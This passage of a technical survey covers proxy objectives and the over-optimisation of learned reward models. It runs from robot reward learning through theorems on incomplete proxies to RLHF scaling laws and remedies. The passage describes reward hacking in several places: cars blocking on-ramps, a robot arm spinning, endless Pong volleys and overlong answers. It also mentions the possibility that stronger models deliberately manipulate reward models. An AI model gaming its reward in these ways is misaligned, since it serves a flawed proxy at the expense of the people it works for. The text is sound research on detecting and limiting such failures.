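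Discarding misleading evidence seems to account for much of the improvement. A version that only pushed irrelevant weights towards zero did better than standard active learning but worse than the full method. The full method also beat a version that aimed its questions at the under-demonstrated features without revising its beliefs.

The robot can also name the under-demonstrated feature and ask the person to focus on it when choosing. In simulations with one under-demonstrated feature, scores peaked after a few questions and then declined. If the person thinks only about the laptop, their answers don't show how much extra path length they would accept to avoid it. The method limits the length of the weight vector, so as the laptop weight grows, the weights on well-demonstrated features shrink.

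Real people benefited more from the explanations than simulated people did. Twelve participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, with and without the revised beliefs and with and without an explanation. Both changes improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked best together. Explanations helped real people even without the revised beliefs, whereas in simulation, explanations alone levelled off below standard active learning. This is possibly because the simulated people could weigh all the features consistently without guidance, which is hard for a real person watching two similar movements.

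Answering questions was also physically easier than guiding the arm. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but the difference was not significant.

This second study gave the robot the correct diagnosis and used simulated initial demonstrations, so it did not test detection with people either. In the simulations, where the robot made its own diagnosis, it sometimes flagged a feature that the person had demonstrated well. Its estimate of that feature's weight then went back to zero, and the score was lower until enough answers had replaced the lost information.

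The opposite mistake may be harder to correct. If a person always takes the short route past the laptop and the robot does not flag closeness, its estimate of the laptop weight will stay confidently near zero, and it will have little reason to ask about it. The problem is smaller if the laptop stayed in the corner, because the demonstrations leave its weight uncertain and the robot still has a reason to ask, even if the feature counts as well demonstrated under the variance test. But to ask, the robot needs two movements that differ in closeness to the laptop, and there may be none in the original scene. The questions are simulator animations, so an engineer could move the laptop in the simulator without setting up a new session.

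A final test with a real robot arm, a knife, a stove and a cat shows that the definition of a feature also matters. When distance to the cat was under-demonstrated, standard active learning still brought the knife closer to the cat after ten questions than the new method did. The stove results were harder to judge by eye because the stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. Questions about the listed feature can settle its weight, but they cannot reveal that the person cares about distance to the edge, which is not listed.

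## 2020 to 2026: when optimising an incomplete objective must end in loss

A robot with an incomplete feature list may optimise an objective that omits something important. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. Russell was replying on Edge.org to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which called fears of autonomous machines a distraction. In a passage reprinted by FHI, a research institute in Oxford, he added that the problem needs solving even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around people.

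Russell offered no proof, and the word "often" leaves open when this happens. A forum post on the remark, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that it isn't obviously true of an objective with an ordinary target. A program that must make as many widgets as possible always gains by taking more resources, but one that must make 15 seems to have little reason to go on once it makes 15. The post then finds a complication. If v is the number of widgets and the objective is −(v − 15)², its expected value is

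−variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)²

Even with the mean at exactly 15, the program can raise its score by making output steadier, so it pushes the variance to an extreme.

### A model with a shared resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, gave conditions under which Russell's "often" becomes "always". A state of the world in their model is a list of L *attributes*, which are features that people want more of. The model has four other parts:

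- **Utility.** The person's true utility U increases with every attribute.
- **A resource constraint.** A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also increases with every attribute. The attributes therefore compete for a limited resource.
- **Floors.** Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- **A proxy.** The robot's objective depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of those.

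The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. These are the model's only assumptions about how the robot searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process converges to a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove it, suppose that some omitted attribute k is above its floor at s*. Lowering k slightly frees some of the resource, which the robot can use to raise a listed attribute j while staying within the constraint. The proxy increases with j and does not depend on k, so the new state scores higher than s*. This contradicts the fact that s* has the highest feasible score.

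The proof applies to both learned and hand-written objectives, but many robot tasks don't meet its assumptions. For example, closeness to the laptop is zero beyond 0.3 metres, so a robot gains nothing on that feature by moving further away. The proof also assumes that the attributes compete. If the laptop is in a far corner, the shortest path across the table stays clear of it, even though the objective omits closeness to the laptop.

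### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement.

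Suppose that all floors are zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. One possible path is:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the listed attributes start low, and increasing them from there uses little of the resource. Giving up 0.1 of diversity allows almost 0.1 more revenue at (5, 5, 5, 5), but only about 0.014 more at (7, 7, 1, 1). The trade-off is curved, like the earlier one in which f₂ could not fall below 1/f₁. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

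The squared constraint fits their assumptions only for values of zero or more. Below zero, lowering a value increases its square, which uses up the resource instead of freeing it. The system would therefore stop lowering diversity at zero, even if the floor were −10.

### When the loss has no limit

Driving omitted attributes to their floors need not be bad, since the floors may be high or the attributes unimportant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss. For any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. A robot that keeps moving in any direction therefore eventually runs out of the resource or falls below the chosen level of utility.

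If the condition holds for every level, optimising any incomplete proxy lowers utility to any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophy paper about this model, makes the role of the floors clear. The two attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neth sets both floors at zero. Lowering the floor for beauty gives the other rows:

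| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32, so the optimiser ends up giving away beauty for almost nothing.

If the trade-off is linear, optimising the proxy need not reduce utility. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x lowers utility by 1 but allows one more unit of y, which raises utility by 2. Proxy and utility therefore rise together, however low the floor on x is.

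Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining harm. It is too weak, because it can hold even when optimisation helps. In the happiness example with both floors at zero, a world that starts at (2, 2) improves from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and the optimiser ends in the same corner, but compactness fails.

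Neth's preferred condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that an optimiser that converges must end in a state worse than the starting one. The condition depends only on how the person ranks states. It holds for the start at (3, 3) and fails for the start at (2, 2).

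Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender system narrowly fails the condition, because a state with diversity at zero and the other attributes at 5.77 has a utility of 17.3, slightly above the initial 17. Optimising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives both omitted attributes to zero. To guarantee harm, it would be enough to require that every state with *all* omitted attributes at their floors be worse than the initial state.

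All these results concern the long run. They do not show how far an optimiser can go before utility starts to fall. Neth notes that showing this would require assumptions about the optimiser's path.

### What the remedies require

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy scores changes in the listed attributes as true utility would with the others fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6 and 7, the recommender can raise revenue and engagement to 2.74 each, which increases utility from 17 to 18.5. But this requires the robot to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed for it.

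People can also intervene at regular intervals, either changing the proxy or switching the robot off, but this alone guarantees nothing. The robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone can react. Switching it off immediately is the only safe choice against that worst case.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which wastes nothing. It never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing some attribute less and none more. The person then chooses which attributes to list by their *sensitivity*:

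sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient gain in the proxy close to the current state also increases utility.

In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.083 for diversity and 0.071 for well-being, so the designers' proxy is good at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

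This remedy has several conditions:

- The person must know the current sensitivities.
- The robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to update the proxy in time.
- If the proxy can list at most J attributes, the J + 1 most sensitive ones must not be tied.

A tie in sensitivity can end the guarantee before the best state is reached. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where utility is only 19.2, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no proxy with two attributes has the guarantee.

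Combining the remedies reaches the best state. The person always lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant while it trades between those two. The recommender needs four updates:

| Proxy lists | State afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | (2, 2, 6, 7) | 17 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.48, 2, 6, 5.48) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | (5.48, 4.47, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.90 |
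| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The proofs also assume that utility is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last. Neth objects, more practically, that choosing the right pair at each step requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

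Neth suggests stopping whenever true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. A person watching a robot arm can often tell, since they can easily see a hand approaching a laptop. Telling is harder when the effects are delayed, or when something other than the optimiser may be causing them.

### Proxies that mention every attribute

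A proxy can also be crude without omitting any attribute. Neth gives the example of someone who cares about αx + βy, does not know the weights, and uses x + y instead. A learned cost with a complete feature list and some wrong weights is a proxy of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover this case, because they require at least one omitted attribute.

Such proxies can do much better than incomplete ones. Suppose the recommender's proxy is a weighted sum of all four attributes, but its weights on revenue and engagement are too high. Optimising it as far as possible gives:

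| Weight on revenue and engagement, relative to the other two | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 |
| 2 | 19.0 |
| 4.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 15.5 |
| Other two omitted | 14.1 |

The two weights could be up to about four times too high and the system would still improve on its starting state.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examined how bad a proxy can be if it increases with every attribute. They define an *optimiser* as any process that takes an objective g, a starting distribution over states and a level of optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. It must meet these requirements:

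1. At k = 0, the distribution does not change.
2. The average of g never falls as k increases.
3. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value, and the average of g approaches that value.

One example multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k·g) and rescales the results to sum to one. This has the same exponential form as the standard demonstrator model, with k in place of β and value in place of cost.

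Cross and colleagues call g *catastrophic* if, as k grows, the average true value falls to its lowest possible level for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some probability. They call it *η-catastrophic* if the average ends at or below some chosen level η. An objective that leads to disaster under only some optimisers does not meet the definition.

The *Pareto frontier* consists of the states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the feasible values of the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy that increases with every attribute exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a true value of η or less. Every state on the frontier is the unique best state for some proxy that increases with every attribute.

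In Cross and colleagues' example, a restaurant's purchasing agent cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. An objective can increase with both attributes and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

For the recommender, the worst point on the frontier is a state with one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, which has a utility of only 10. The following proxy leads there:

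revenue + (engagement³ + diversity³ + well-being³)/1000

This proxy always increases with all four attributes, yet optimising it gives a worse result than optimising the proxy that omitted two of them. A weighted sum would need extreme weights to do nearly as badly. With revenue weighted 100 times as heavily as each of the other attributes, final utility is 10.3. Restricting the learner to weighted sums therefore gives some protection, but only if the weights are roughly right.

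Including every attribute guarantees that the optimiser ends on the frontier. The recommender's utility can't end below 10, although a state with zero utility is feasible. The guarantee helps little in the cup and laptop example, because all three routes are on the frontier. A learned cost with positive weights on path length, tilt and closeness could still favour the straight route past the laptop.

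### Catastrophic objectives that pass a test

Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing an agent before deployment could rule out catastrophic objectives. In the simplest version of their test, the world has N states, and the person and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes if its values differ from the person's in no more than a fixed share of states.

If the person considers no state perfect and does not value all states equally, a catastrophic objective can pass exactly when the permitted share is at least 1/N, or one state. The proof changes only the value of the worst state, raising it to 1. If the person gives m states a value of 1 and uses at least three different values in all, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because a catastrophic objective must then undervalue all m perfect states as well as overvalue the worst one.

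Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach:

| Outcome | Person's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes. With the exponential optimiser and four outcomes that are equally likely at the start, the probability of a crash is 25 percent at k = 0, about 70 percent at k = 10, and more than 99 percent at k = 50. If the person had rated the first outcome at 1.0, an agent would have to be wrong about half the outcomes to be catastrophic.

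The number of outcomes doubles with each switch, so 20 switches give more than a million. If none of these outcomes is perfect, only a test that permits no errors could exclude every catastrophic objective.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous world with bounded values. The agent passes the test if it is unlikely to disagree with the person by more than a small amount on randomly sampled states. However strict the test, some catastrophic objective passes. That objective relies mainly on a spike in value at the worst state, so narrow that random samples almost always miss it. A weighted sum of a few smooth features could not contain an arbitrary spike of this kind, but a flexible neural network might.

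### Whether training would produce them

Cross and colleagues point out that although a catastrophic objective can pass a test, training may not be likely to produce such an objective. They add that their spiked objective is not a natural one. Estimating the risk would require knowing how probable each objective is after training.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose the railway has 20 switches, the best outcome has a true value of 0.9, and only one outcome is the worst. If training gives one randomly chosen outcome a random value between 0 and 1, the chance that the worst outcome ends up with the highest value is about 1 in 10 million.

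If training instead makes such errors in 1 percent of outcomes, about 10,500 of them, at least one will almost certainly have a value above 0.9. A powerful optimiser will then choose an outcome because of an error. Since the errors are random, this is equivalent to picking an outcome at random. The result could be very bad if most switch settings cause a crash, but it is unlikely to be the worst possible.

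Errors in learned objectives are often systematic. For example, Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed because of a correlation in nearly all its training data. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple objectives. However, any probabilities based on this assumption would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, a problem also found in Armstrong and Mindermann's work on inferring preferences.

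*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in a different model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people use an astronomical number of bits to specify the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on present performance, however few bits people use. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with *quantilizers*, which choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

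## 2017 to 2026: over-optimisation of learned reward models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not establish how far an optimiser can go before the true objective starts to fall. Researchers have measured this most carefully in language models, which companies train with reward functions learned from human judgements.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network r̂ learned to predict their choices:

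P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r̂(clip 1)) / (exp(r̂(clip 1)) + exp(r̂(clip 2)))

Here r̂(clip) is the total predicted reward over the clip. A reinforcement learner maximised r̂ while people kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour and the network kept learning from their answers. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Like maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, this method combines a noisy-choice model, a fitted objective and an optimiser. The choice model is the usual exponential demonstrator model with only two options, so the learner doesn't have to sum over every possible trajectory. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

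The main differences are that the network has no feature list and that people judge the learner's own behaviour, including mistakes that no demonstrator would make. Comparisons can therefore correct a fault that demonstrations would never reveal, but only if people keep comparing behaviour after the fault appears. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the network captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys.

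Language models go through a similar process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a model on human-written examples, which gives a starting model π₀. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Finally, an optimiser looks for a policy π that maximises

(average learned reward) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

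The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the new policy gives. It measures, in units called *nats*, how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the starting model gives a certain response 2 percent of the time, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. A simpler optimiser, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

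### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true reward at every stage, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

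The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and the starting model's score set to zero, two curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

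Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The language model's size mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and so gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

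Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in true reward on responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the optimiser then produces answers that are far too long. They had seen this in other experiments. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising.

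The curves compare the proxy only with the gold model, which stands in for people, so they do not show any gap between the gold model and what people want. If both models neglect the same feature, its drift does not appear in the curves. The leading models of 2026 are also far stronger than those in the study. Gao and colleagues warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may break down for stronger ones.

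### What later measurements changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A curve of the best-of-n type fitted about equally well, so the curve's rise and fall seem more certain than its exact formula.

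KL distance is a less reliable gauge than the smooth curves suggest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that, even with a single method, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was already severely over-optimised at distances where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed. An engineer therefore can't assume that a distance that is safe for one model is safe for another.

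Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons provide all the information about them. A policy within a KL distance K of the starting policy can then gain at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

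where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further brings no additional benefit. The logarithm grows very slowly. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward grew with the number of comparisons, M, roughly in line with √(log M) and much more slowly than √M. For the smallest proxy, a fit with log M worked about as well. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

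The theory also helps explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. Aouad and colleagues prove that the bound can nearly be achieved with an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, average learned reward equals average true reward for every policy, so harder optimisation does no harm on average. Limited data alone would therefore make the curve level off, and for it to fall, the reward model must also estimate expected reward incorrectly from its data.

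*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL distance for reward models that judge responses by generating text, but does not fit a law to these plots.

### Why a low test error does not limit the loss

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a learned reward that looks accurate but leads to worse behaviour. A language model can give one of three responses to a prompt. Each response has a true probability of being acceptable to the user, and a learned reward that gives 60 percent weight to acceptability and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature.

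| Response | How often the starting model gives it | Probability of being acceptable | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For the starting model's responses, the learned reward correlates with acceptability at about 0.88 and correctly ranks 92 percent of random pairs of different responses. The only errors involve response C, which is rare. But C has the highest learned reward, so an optimiser without a penalty always picks it. The average probability of acceptance then falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

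With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ). Lowering λ produces the same rise and fall as in the language-model experiments:

| Penalty weight λ | Distance in nats | Share of response C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
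| 0.04 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A better test score would not prevent the fall in acceptability. Suppose the starting model gives response C a hundred times less often, in 0.02 percent of cases. The learned reward now ranks 99.9 percent of pairs correctly, and a set of 1,000 comparisons has a 67 percent chance of not including C. A strong enough optimiser still always picks C, and acceptability still ends at 0.4, although the optimiser has to move 8.5 nats from the starting model instead of 3.9. A test measures the average error on the starting model's responses, so it gives little weight to a rare response that an optimiser can make thousands of times more likely.

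Tien and colleagues call this problem *reward misidentification*. Like their feeding robot's reward, a misidentified reward can have high test accuracy because it relies on features that correlate with the right ones. In their reaching task, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But it also rewarded the speed of one joint, so the robot trained to maximise it folded its arm and spun. Test accuracy was generally a poor guide to results, and in some cases a reward with higher accuracy led to worse behaviour.

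The best way to expose such errors is to test the reward on what the optimiser produces. Christiano and colleagues did this by continuing to ask people for comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that their reinforcement-learning curve restarts each time people retrain the reward model. Under this assumption, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short.

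### Penalising distance from the starting model

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against over-optimisation in RLHF. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it. Gao and colleagues add that this result may depend on the training settings.

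*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can also fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have a very high average learned reward while staying extremely close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

Suppose the starting model gives a response with an error above t with probability 1/t². A new policy gives such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. For any large t, this raises the average learned reward by at least about 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives these responses 1 percent of the time and is about 0.08 nats from the starting model. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them 0.001 percent of the time and the distance is only 0.00015 nats. If the errors were light-tailed,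 with probability exp(−t) of exceeding t, the same gain would require about 10 nats however large t was.

If errors and true usefulness are light-tailed and independent of each other, and usefulness has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty instead makes the optimal policy's true usefulness rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably does not hold in practice.

They tested two reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards were mostly roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards from the larger model. A language model that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for these models, although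 future ones could differ. Capping the learned reward would rule out that case but not ordinary over-optimisation, which is possible in Gans's example even though no reward there exceeds 0.64.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Small changes in action can add up to a large change in outcome. A robot arm that turns slightly further towards the laptop at each waypoint may never take an unusual action, yet it will end up somewhere the person never went. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise differences in how often the new and starting policies visit each state and take each action there. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence:

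χ² = (average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) under the new policy) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the discounted shares of time that the new and starting policies spend taking action a in state s. If the new policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives 2 percent of the time, the χ² divergence is 49 and the KL divergence is 3.9, so χ² penalises rare behaviour much more heavily.

Their guarantee depends on r, the correlation between learned and true reward under the starting policy. If each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy, then

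true gain ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

In Gans's example, the policy with λ = 0.04 has a χ² divergence of about 0.88. The formula guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.086, and it actually rises by 0.118. For the policy that always gives response C, the formula allows acceptability to fall by up to 0.373, and it actually falls by 0.343. To use the guarantee, an engineer needs a good estimate of r, and the new policy must never enter a state that the starting policy never visits.

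Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed. An unrestricted optimiser raised the average by having the cars it controlled block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely. In the glucose simulation, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, and in the pandemic simulation, it leaves out the political damage from restrictions. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

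| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented disaster in all three tasks. The χ² penalty also allowed large improvements in traffic and glucose control, but in the pandemic task, where the proxy lacked a feature, it achieved only about 11 percent of the possible improvement. These results use whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, which an engineer would not normally know.

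For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalties on actions and on states are equivalent. The starting model scored 16.37. Training raised the score to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, but lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between penalising actions and penalising states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because their earlier actions affect the situations they meet later.

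### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for over-optimisation in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. In 19.3 percent of about 30,000 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, but the result shows that over-optimisation can occur without a language model or a neural network.

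Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. An optimiser moves in the direction of the learned reward until it reaches a face, then moves along that face.

For example, suppose the true reward is x + y and the learned reward is x − 0.2y. In open space, the optimiser takes steps of (1, −0.2), each of which raises the true reward by 0.8. It then reaches a boundary where it can only take steps of (0.3, −1). Each of these steps still raises the learned reward by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 0.7.

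Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Any such rule requires a bound on the error in the learned reward. If the true reward is at most θ degrees from the learned one, a step within 90 − θ degrees of the learned reward cannot lower the true reward. In the example, the two rewards are 56 degrees apart, so the limit is 34 degrees, and the step along the face exceeds it at 62 degrees from the learned reward. An engineer who underestimates θ will let the optimiser continue too long, and one who overestimates it will give up some safe improvement.

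### Ensembles and quantilizers

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on different samples of the data. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than asking about random clips. An optimiser can also use the lowest prediction instead of the average, as in the worst-case planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for sets of candidate rewards.

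Averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. If each of m models has error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of the average error is

v · (c + (1 − c)/m)

With c = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models removes only half the variance. Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as a preference for long answers. Aouad and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. They cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title also includes the words "do not eliminate reward hacking".

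A *quantilizer* limits the optimiser without changing the learned reward. It ranks the starting policy's actions by learned reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the starting policy takes each one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if no action has negative harm and the starting policy causes an average harm of h, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most h/q, however wrong the learned reward is.

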